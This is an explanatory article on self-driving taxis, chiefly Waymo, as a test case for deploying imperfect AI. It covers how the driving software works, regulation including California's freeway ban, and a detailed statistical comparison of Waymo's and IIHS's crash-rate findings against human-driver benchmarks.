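# Self-driving cars as a test case for deploying imperfect AI: lives saved and new kinds of failure

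## What driverless cars are and what question they pose

A driverless car travels on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Its automated driving system (ADS), made up of software and sensors, does all of the driving within set conditions. In the United States, most of these cars work as taxis that passengers order through a phone app. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and still belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs by far the largest American fleet. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by November 2026 it was carrying more than half a million trips a week.

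Driverless cars interest people who study AI in general as well as those who study traffic. A person can usually check the output of a chatbot or coding tool before it has any effect, but a driverless car acts on its own among pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to use it, and it can kill them. People mostly argue in the abstract about whether to release a machine that makes mistakes when the humans it replaces make mistakes too. With driverless cars, they can put numbers to the question, because police forces and insurers have counted human drivers' failures for decades.

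### How the software drives

An ADS repeats four tasks many times a second.

A driverless car first scans its surroundings with sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (a device that measures distance with laser pulses). Software combines their readings into a model of the scene that locates objects such as a van, a row of cones or a cyclist moving at 12 miles an hour. Waymo's cars carry all three kinds of sensor and work out their own position by matching the sensor readings against a detailed map that the company made earlier.

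The software then predicts what everything that moves will do over the next few seconds. It usually considers several possibilities for each road user and assigns each a probability. For example, a cyclist coming up behind a parked van may stop or swing out into the lane.

Planning means choosing the car's own path and speed. The software compares possible paths by collision risk, legality, progress and ride comfort. Control turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration. By then new sensor readings have arrived, and the loop starts again.

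Neural networks, which engineers train on large numbers of examples, do most of the sensing and prediction and a growing part of the planning. Some newer designs merge several tasks into one network. With either design, engineers do not write a rule for every situation, and they cannot tell from the code what the car will do in a new one. An error in one task can also cause errors in the next. If the sensing software labels a closed lane as open, the planning software can choose a smooth, seemingly lawful path into a construction site.

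### Levels of automation and operating conditions

Many ordinary new cars can steer and keep their distance on a motorway, and drivers often call that "self-driving". The engineering body SAE International uses a six-level scale to distinguish degrees of driving automation.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
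| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road all the time and stays responsible |
| 3 | Does all of the driving in set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all of the driving in set conditions and stops safely if it cannot go on | Nothing; no driver needed |
| 5 | Does all of the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing; no driver needed |

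Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Driverless cars are Level 4, the highest level anyone has deployed, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. A Level 4 car can drive without a human driver, though it may still carry a test driver while the company develops the system. Driverless miles, those with no human driver in the vehicle, therefore matter most as evidence. Waymo calls them "rider-only" miles, which is slightly misleading because many of the cars are empty. State data for the third quarter of 2026 show no rider aboard for 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

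The "set conditions" in the table are the places, roads, speeds and weather that the developer designed the system for. Engineers call these the "operational design domain". A company typically starts with a few districts and adds more as it gains confidence.

Regulators can also narrow the operating conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for testing and deployment, could previously only suspend or revoke a permit. Rules of April 2026 also let it restrict the area, road types, weather or hours in which a fleet runs (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The DMV used such a power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. On 5 November three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on US 101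 near Burlingame, and the next day another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere but kept carrying passengers on surface streets. It also continued testing on freeways with trained people behind the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

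Operating conditions also limit what crash records can show. A driverless car's record on city streets in dry weather is little evidence of how safely it would drive on freeways or in snow, and a fair comparison would be with human drivers on the same sort of roads.

### Remote assistance

No driverless fleet runs entirely without people. When the software cannot decide how to proceed, for example because a delivery lorry is blocking the lane and may or may not move, the car can send its camera images to a remote member of staff, who answers a question or suggests a path. This is called remote assistance. The ADS controls the steering and brakes throughout. The helper cannot protect a child who runs into the road, because such an emergency is over before anyone could look at the images and reply.

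Remote driving, in which a distant person steers the car, differs from remote assistance, but public data do not always distinguish them. The federal crash reports that Teoh and colleagues used put both in a single category. California makes a more useful distinction by counting a car as immobilised if it stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue driving itself, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that continues driving itself after getting an answer from remote assistance does not count as immobilised.

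The cars need this help fairly often. Hubbard gives 161,824 remote assistance stops for Waymo in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every hundred rides, or one every 200 miles or so. That figure measures how often the software relies on people, not how many near misses it has. A fleet therefore needs enough staff and a working data link to run normally.

### Who runs driverless cars, and how many

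Waymo carried 15 million rides in 2025. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 US cities with service at the end of October 2026 and 15 more that the company listed as next. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports 13 operating areas in mid-November. The counts presumably differ because the two draw the boundaries differently. Only five areas had freeway service before Waymo paused it: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

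Waymo's fleet has grown from about 2,500 cars early in 2026, according to Electrek, to roughly 4,000 in October. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* relays a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months. Rides have grown more slowly than Waymo hoped. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) spoke of a million a week by the end of 2026, but the company's public figure in November was still "over half a million", much the same as in March. Miles are a better guide to exposure, and FutureSearch's *waymo weekly paid rides q4 2026* estimates that Waymo drove 6 million driverless miles a week in late November, up from about 3.9 million in the second quarter. Americans drive about 63 billion miles a week, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in ten thousand.

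By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. All of these places have mild winters. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo did not open in Denver, where winters are harsher, until 1 September. Waymo also plans to start in London and Tokyo, but *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reports that British authorities had not issued a permit for London by mid-September.

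Other American companies are far behind. Tesla runs a taxi service in Austin and San Francisco, but early in 2026 Electrek found that people still supervised most of it, from inside the cars or from vehicles following them. Amazon's Zoox opened to riders in Las Vegas and San Francisco in late 2025 with a vehicle that has no steering wheel. General Motors' Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, lost its California permits after a crash in 2023 and never again carried the public without a driver. In California, 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver aboard, but only six have ever received a permit to test without one. The other large market is China, where Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate driverless taxis.

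### Road deaths, regulators and the crash involvement rate

Road crashes killed about 1.19 million people worldwide in 2021, according to the World Health Organization's most recent estimate. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated 39,345 road deaths in 2024, about 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. Its estimate for the first half of 2025 was about 8% lower than for the first half of 2024. Roughly three in ten American road deaths involve a drunk driver. Much of the hope for driverless cars rests on the fact that software does not drink, text or fall asleep.

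NHTSA is also the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It sets standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls, in which a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect and remedies it. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. The separate National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes to find out why they happened and issues recommendations, but it cannot force anyone to follow them. Any permission a company needs to run a driverless service comes from the states, and California's rules are among the most detailed.

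Most public knowledge of driverless crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021. It requires companies to report crashes on public roads in which automation above Level 1 was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to spot defects. For driverless cars, the order at first covered almost any physical contact, so the reports include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park and others hit by a parking barrier. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the threshold closer to the one for crashes that human drivers must report to the police. Human drivers fail to report a large share of their crashes, so the raw counts for driverless cars and human drivers are not directly comparable.

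The order also does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. A crash count means little without the mileage, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if its driving improves. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but most of its competitors publish little or nothing.

Crash rates per mile can still mislead, because counting crashes and counting crashed vehicles can give different rates that are both correct. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles have crashed, which is 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

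Suppose one of the two cars is driverless. It and the human driver each have a record of one crash in 100 miles, so a fair comparison should rate them equally safe. If an analyst instead compares the driverless car's record with the overall figure of 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, the driverless car looks twice as dangerous as the human driver it collided with. The two methods agree for crashes that involve only one vehicle, so the size of the error depends on the mix of single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes.

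The remedy is to count vehicles on both sides. The crash involvement rate is the number of vehicles involved in crashes of a given kind per million miles driven. Teoh and colleagues use this rate, and Waymo states its human benchmarks the same way, as "crashed vehicle" rates. The rate doesn't account for blame, so a car hit from behind at a red light counts just as much as the car that hit it.

### Three claims to test

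Decisions about whether, when and under what rules to allow these cars on the road depend on three claims. All three could be true, which would make the decisions harder.

One is that the cars cause less harm, on average, than human drivers would over the same miles. Testing this means counting harms, and Waymo's mileage records are the largest body of evidence. Comparable human miles are hard to find, and deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet can drive for years before its record provides much evidence about them.

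The cars also fail in ways that people do not. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road. Human drivers run red lights and misjudge gaps, but a dark signal does not normally leave them stranded. Shared software adds another risk, because the same fault can be present in thousands of cars at once, whereas a person who misreads a road closure affects only one car. The three cars that entered the closure on US 101 ran software from the same developer. An excellent average safety record over millions of miles can hide such problems, particularly if their main effect is to block a fire engine and nobody records an injury.

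The last claim is that nobody can specify in advance everything the cars should do. Even detailed traffic law leaves a good deal to judgement, such as when to cross a solid line to get round a fallen branch. The DMV's terms for reopening the freeways require Waymo to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and, in Potter's account, "other roadway hazards", a category with no obvious limit. A regulator with a complete list could test a car against it and approve or reject the car before it carried passengers. If nobody can complete the list, regulators have to let cars onto the road on weaker grounds and keep the power to remove them.

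## Crash rates in Waymo's own mileage records

Waymo publishes a dataset, the Safety Impact Data Hub, that compares its driverless cars with human drivers. The dataset is the largest public record of its kind, and Waymo updates it about every three months. The latest release, dated 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

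Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million of those miles. It estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 on comparable roads, so its own rate is 82% lower. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle is also 82% lower, at 0.29 against 1.61. The percentage reduction is largest for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, at 0.01 against 0.21, or 95% when calculated from unrounded rates. All of these rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Injuries count whether the person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot.

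The reductions changed little between March and June 2026. Waymo's March release (2026), covering 170 million miles, reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 83% fewer with airbag deployments and 82% fewer with any injury. Its June release (2026), covering 220 million miles, reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82%, respectively. Each release includes all the miles from the one before, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies would be.

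Waymo's researchers developed the method in papers for the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered only 7.1 million miles. Waymo's website summarizes the result as 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against 2.80 for human drivers, or 85% fewer, while *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, cites the paper for a reduction of 80%. The same team's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Peer review covers the method and those earlier results, while the newer figures come from Waymo applying the method to more miles.

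### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human rate of 3.77 is harder to establish than Waymo's 0.67. Companies that run driverless cars must tell the federal regulator about every crash with an alleged injury, but nobody keeps a full list of human drivers' crashes. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash Data* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2024) sets out most of the steps for estimating the human rate.

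The benchmark for human drivers starts with state records of police-reported crashes and state estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways from both the crashes and the miles. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the benchmark and make a fleet that works on city streets look worse than it is.

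Next they count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate by mistake would cut the human benchmark by 44%.

The next adjustment is for underreporting. Blincoe and colleagues, in a 2023 study for NHTSA, used police reports, insurance data and a national phone survey to estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. If police records include only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the full rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or about 47% higher.

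The adjustment for underreporting is probably the weakest part of the benchmark. The 32% is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges evidence that reporting differs from place to place. The figure has no simple confidence interval because it combines several sources. Waymo applies the adjustment only to the any-injury rate and leaves the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks as the police recorded them. Some of those crashes must go unreported too, so these two comparisons, if anything, slightly understate Waymo's safety advantage. The airbag comparison is a useful check because it shows an 82% reduction without any adjustment.

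The last step is to reweight the benchmark towards the districts where Waymo drives most. People order taxis mainly in dense areas, where crashes are more common. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how to allow for this. They divide each city into cells of about half a square mile and calculate the human crash rate in each one. They then average the cells, giving each a weight equal to its share of Waymo's miles:

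benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crashes in the cell ÷ human miles in the cell)

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles downtown, their average is 1.6. A taxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 3.1, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of miles.

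The effect on the real figures is smaller but still large. Waymo's release notes (2025) show that, on data to July 2024, reweighting raised the any-injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, and the airbag benchmark by 18%, from 1.45 to 1.71.

Both adjustments make Waymo look better, so the table shows the current benchmark with each one removed, assuming that reweighting still raises the rate by 29%, as it did in 2024.

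| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without reweighting | 2.92 | 77% |
| Without the underreporting adjustment | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without either | 1.98 | 66% |

There are good reasons for both adjustments, and 66% is almost certainly too low. Even without them, Waymo's cars have about a third as many injury crashes as the benchmark.

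### Which Waymo crashes count

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it files under NHTSA's Standing General Order, and it publishes the reports' reference numbers so that others can look them up. To make its count comparable with police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or nothing touched it, because police do not count such cars as crashed vehicles.

Counting only the crashes a car is physically involved in is fair as a comparison, but it misses crashes the car helps cause without being hit. For example, if a driverless car stops in the road and the driver behind swerves into a third car, the crash does not count, though it would have if that driver had hit the driverless car. The human benchmark also misses such crashes, but the omission matters more for driverless cars if they stop in odd places more often than people do.

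Outsiders have found mistakes in Waymo's crash data, and questions from two readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, led to some of the changes in its October 2024 release. Waymo had counted an injury only when the federal report gave its severity, which left out people who said they were hurt but whose injuries were of "unknown" severity. It began counting those injuries, which added four older crashes. It also added a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike and the riderless bike tumbled into the Waymo's lane. The collision with the Waymo had not hurt the rider, but police databases would have counted an injury anywhere in the sequence. A few months later, Waymo found that its downloadable file had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injury, though the published rates were correct.

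Waymo no longer compares its property-damage-only crashes with those of human drivers. Human records of such crashes were always poor, and the federal rules of June 2025 made the comparison harder by setting different reporting thresholds for different kinds of minor crash, which no human data match. Dropping the comparison matters little for studying injuries, because in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour.

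Studies of this sort now have a common set of guidelines, the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). Waymo researchers helped write it, as did Eric Teoh and David Kidd of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Its recommendations include matching the human and driverless data as closely as the records allow, and reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Miles per crash can mislead because the same gain of 250,000 miles can represent very different reductions in crashes. A car that goes 1 million miles between crashes, compared with a benchmark of 750,000, has 25% fewer crashes per mile, while a car that goes 500,000 miles, compared with a benchmark of 250,000, has 50% fewer.

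### From rates to numbers of crashes

At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would result in about 1,023 injury crashes (3.77 × 271.3), compared with about 182 at Waymo's rate (0.67 × 271.3). The difference is the 841 fewer crashes that Waymo reports. The company's unrounded percentages and city figures imply that its cars actually had 183 injury crashes.

When it announced the release, Waymo concluded from this that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming each crash would have hurt at least one person. "At least" is too strong, because 841 is an estimate and about a third of the 1,023 human crashes used to calculate it were not recorded by police.

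Chance also affects the count of 183 injury crashes. The usual way to account for this is a Poisson interval, which treats crashes as rare events that happen independently at a steady rate. The 95% interval for the fleet's true average over this distance runs from 157 to 212 crashes, which corresponds to reductions of 85% to 79%. Chance is therefore a minor source of uncertainty for injury crashes, smaller than the benchmark.

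Waymo's comparison for serious injuries involves very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 94.82%. Since 55 is 94.82% of 58, the benchmark must predict about 58 crashes, and Waymo must have had three. The city rates are consistent with this count, with one crash in Phoenix and two in the San Francisco Bay Area.

To put an exact Poisson interval on a count of three, find two averages:

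- The lower limit is the average at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three crashes or more. This is 0.62.
- The upper limit is the average at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three crashes or fewer. This is 8.77.

Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.032 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. This is 85% to 99% below the 58 crashes expected at the human rate. The true rate could therefore be nearly three times the observed rate and still be far below the human benchmark.

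The count of serious crashes could change, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only if the police report does, and marks the case "unknown" until it can get that report. The June release also implies three serious crashes, against about 50 expected, so the newest three months seem to have added none. But police reports are most likely to be missing for those months. Three more serious crashes would bring the reduction down to 90%.

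Deaths are part of this category, but Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare them separately.

### Millions of miles against trillions

Statistically, Waymo's 271 million miles are not too small a sample to compare with the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. The precision of the comparison depends on the number of crashes on each side, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the side with fewer crashes.

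The precision of Waymo's comparison with human drivers depends almost entirely on its own crash count, as an older set of its figures shows. Over 71.1 million miles, its cars had 34 airbag crashes, a rate 71% below the human benchmark, which came from 17.8 billion miles and included about 29,000 crashed vehicles. If *a* is the Waymo count and *b* the human count, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the rates is roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). Here 1/*a* is 0.029 and 1/*b* is 0.00003, so the 34 Waymo crashes determine nearly all of the width of the interval, which runs from about 59% to 79% fewer crashes. Even trillions more human miles would barely narrow it. Waymo recalculated the comparison with different amounts of human driving and found that the reduction would still be statistically significant with only 10 million human miles. Above 100 million, the interval barely changed.

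A large difference is also easier to detect than a small one, so a fleet only 5% safer than human drivers would need many more miles to prove it.

A stronger version of the objection is that the miles may not represent the driving people want to know about. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' point that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. More miles on the same streets would narrow the interval but would not show how the cars perform elsewhere.

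The Poisson calculation also assumes that crashes are independent. That is reasonable for human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, but one fault could affect thousands of cars running the same software in a single week. The interval accounts for chance variation in the past record, but not for a fault that a future update might introduce.

### Results by city

Waymo has fewer injury and airbag crashes than the benchmark in all five areas.

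| Area | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo / human | Airbag crashes per million miles: Waymo / human | Serious-injury crashes per million miles: Waymo / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 / 1.95 (71% lower) | 0.30 / 1.32 (77% lower) | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 / 6.71 (90% lower) | 0.32 / 1.93 (84% lower) | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 / 2.49 (65% lower) | 0.28 / 1.23 (77% lower) | 0.00 / 0.15 |
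| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 / 3.25 (84% lower) | 0.24 / 2.32 (90% lower) | 0.00 / 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 / 6.44 (87% lower) | 0.23 / 2.77 (92% lower) | 0.00 / 0.22 |

Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little across cities, from 0.52 to 0.86. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 to 6.71, so it largely determines which cities show the biggest reductions. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but nearly 500 of the 841 fewer crashes.

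The accuracy of San Francisco's benchmark therefore matters, and the figure is a little odd. Human drivers there have about 3.5 injury crashes for every airbag crash, compared with 2 in Los Angeles and 1.5 in Phoenix. Dense streets with many pedestrians and cyclists could explain the difference, since a car can injure someone on foot without setting off an airbag. Differences in how police record minor injuries could also contribute. The airbag figures depend less on police recording and still show an 84% reduction in San Francisco.

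Waymo's records show no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. At the human benchmark rate, about ten would be expected in Los Angeles and 1.9 in Atlanta. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would almost never get through the Los Angeles miles without a serious crash, but it would have about a 15% chance of doing so in Atlanta. The "100% reduction" in Atlanta is therefore very weak evidence.

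### Results by type of crash

The next table gives the number of injury crashes that the benchmark predicts for each type and the number Waymo had.

| Type of injury crash | Predicted for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
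| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | 85% |

These types cover 167 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. The rest were presumably head-on or reversing crashes, which have their own categories.

Intersections account for 389 of the 841 fewer crashes, nearly half. Crashes there often happen because someone runs a red light or misjudges a gap, and software that always watches every direction has an obvious advantage. Single-vehicle crashes have almost disappeared. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in reports from every driverless company with the mix among human drivers, without using mileage. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are consistent with Waymo's records.

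Front-to-rear crashes are the exception, making up about a sixth of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts but almost half of those that Waymo's cars have. Excluding them raises Waymo's overall reduction from 82% to 89%.

A likely reason is that a car has little control over the driver behind it. When one human driver runs into the back of another, the benchmark counts both cars, so human drivers are in the front car about as often as the rear one. A fleet that never hit anyone from behind, but was hit as often as human drivers are, would have about half as many front-to-rear crashes. That would be about 85 instead of the 169 the benchmark predicts, which is close to Waymo's actual count of 88.

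The match does not prove this explanation. Waymo's cars may sometimes run into others and get hit less often than average, or they may get hit more often because they brake in ways that surprise people. Waymo's table does not separate hitting from being hit, and the company does not publish judgements of fault. Its airbag figures do fit the explanation, because front airbags usually go off in the car that does the hitting. In crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, one goes off in the human driver's own car about two thirds of the time, compared with about one time in six for Waymo's cars.

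For two other types of crash, the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against 13 predicted, and 19 that followed from an earlier collision, against 30 predicted, but neither difference is statistically significant. In both types, another driver has often lost control before the Waymo can do much to avoid the crash.

### What the comparison leaves out

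Waymo lists several limits of the comparison, including that the benchmark doesn't account for time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. If Waymo does more of its driving at night than human drivers do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. If it does less, the comparison overstates the advantage.

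Neither side of the comparison includes driving in snow, because the five areas get almost none. Waymo's new service in Denver should eventually provide data on it.

The human benchmark covers only surface streets, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The record therefore provides almost no evidence about how the cars handle freeway hazards such as the construction closure on US 101.

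The benchmark also covers all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are. That comparison is sensible for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but a careful, sober person choosing between driving and taking a Waymo would want a stricter one. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and always watching the developing conflict. It cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Public data also do not allow a comparison with human taxi drivers.

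Finally, the record combines every version of the software and hardware since driverless service began, because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few crashes in each group. Recent versions carry the most weight, since about 100 million of the 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026. But if a new version were noticeably worse, its crashes would at first make little difference to a total built up over years. Waymo decides whether a new version is ready before releasing it, using internal tests and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) rather than these figures.

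Waymo publishes its crash list, its miles in each cell and the benchmark data, so other people can repeat the calculations. In the company's June announcement, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute said that Waymo had driven enough for direct comparisons with human drivers, and that consistent results across cities helped support the conclusions. Quartz reports that critics still want more independent evaluation because so much of the evidence comes from the company. Repeating the calculations would not fully answer them, because every rate depends on Waymo's own count of its driverless miles.

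## Outside studies and the records of other companies

The largest outside check on Waymo's record comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues took the mileage from Waymo, the only source, and the crash data from reports that companies file with the federal regulator. But they decided for themselves which crashes to count and built their own benchmark for human drivers from police records and federal estimates of how far people drive.

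### How the institute chose which crashes to count

Companies that run driverless cars report far more of their minor crashes than human drivers do. Waymo adjusts for this by raising the crash count for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues lowered the count for driverless cars.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company with Level 4 cars. They removed duplicates, such as the separate reports that General Motors and Cruise had each filed on every Cruise crash, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes. They also dropped two with unusable narratives, which left 736.

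The researchers read the companies' accounts of these crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "no" for 577 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "yes" for 80. They always answered "yes" if an airbag deployed, and usually "no" if someone complained of pain but left the scene. To avoid making the cars look safer than they were, the researchers counted each "maybe" as a "yes", which made 159 crashes, or 22% of the total. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of those 159 crashes.

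Waymo's result depends heavily on this judgement. Its driverless cars had 372 crashes of any kind in the sample, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the police-recorded rate for human drivers. Counting only the 25 clear cases gives 0.5 per million miles, which is 88% below the human rate. The first comparison includes Waymo's small bumps but only those human crashes serious enough for a police report, while the second probably leaves out some real Waymo crashes.

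As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the federal reports. They found them in 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes. The percentages rise in the expected order, which is reassuring. The researchers also take them as a sign that they counted too many driverless crashes rather than too few. That is less clear, because the percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. But police who attend a crash do not always file a report, and raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave its rate 64% below the human one.

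The companies' narratives are a weak point in any study of this kind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to apply a similar test, then compared the answers with the fixed fields on the same federal forms. The forms listed a police agency in 512 crashes. The model labelled 240 of these as not worth reporting, and in 237 of those 240 the company's narrative had not mentioned the police.

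### What the institute found

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, based on 222 billion miles of driving. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Both rates exclude freeway driving.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Crashes per million miles: Waymo / human | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo / human |
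|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 / 4.63 (76% lower) | 0.25 / 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 / 2.40 (35% lower) | 0.31 / 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 / 4.01 (71% lower) | 0.39 / 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 / 3.48 (3% higher) | 0 / 1.42 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 / 4.06 (68% lower) | 0.28 / 1.49 (81% lower) |

Austin's figure means very little. With only two crashes, Waymo's true rate there could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

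San Francisco's 35% reduction is harder to dismiss, though allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 58%. The way police record crashes probably explains much of the difference from other cities. In the San Francisco area, 53% of human drivers' police-recorded crashes involved a known injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Police around San Francisco seem to record few crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for police reports, $300 against California's $1,000. These differences should affect injury crashes less, and Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 76% lower than human drivers'.

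The 81% reduction in injury crashes is based on 14 Waymo crashes. It excludes seven others because the federal reports listed their injury severity as unknown. Including the unknown cases for both Waymo and the comparison group makes the reduction about 75%.

The study also helps explain why rear-end crashes make up such a large share of Waymo's injury crashes, because it counts the crashes where a Waymo hit the car ahead separately from those where it was hit from behind. In two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human-driven cars, although that difference just misses statistical significance. There is no sign that the cars' braking makes other drivers hit them more often than they hit each other.

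*Where ADS Crashes Differ* supports the same conclusion for driverless cars in general. In the more serious rear-end crashes it covers, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Human drivers do both equally often. Without Waymo, the figure is about 14 per 100, but it is based on so few crashes that it could be as high as 45.

The institute's result for cyclists is inconclusive. Waymo's cars had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, compared with 2.5 expected at the human rate. The confidence interval runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to 269% more.

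Some differences in driving conditions remain. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo did more of its driving on slow streets. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, so its cars may have driven more at night. Nobody has the human mileage by speed limit or hour needed to tell how much either difference matters. The study is also somewhat dated, since its 50 million miles are less than a fifth of what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

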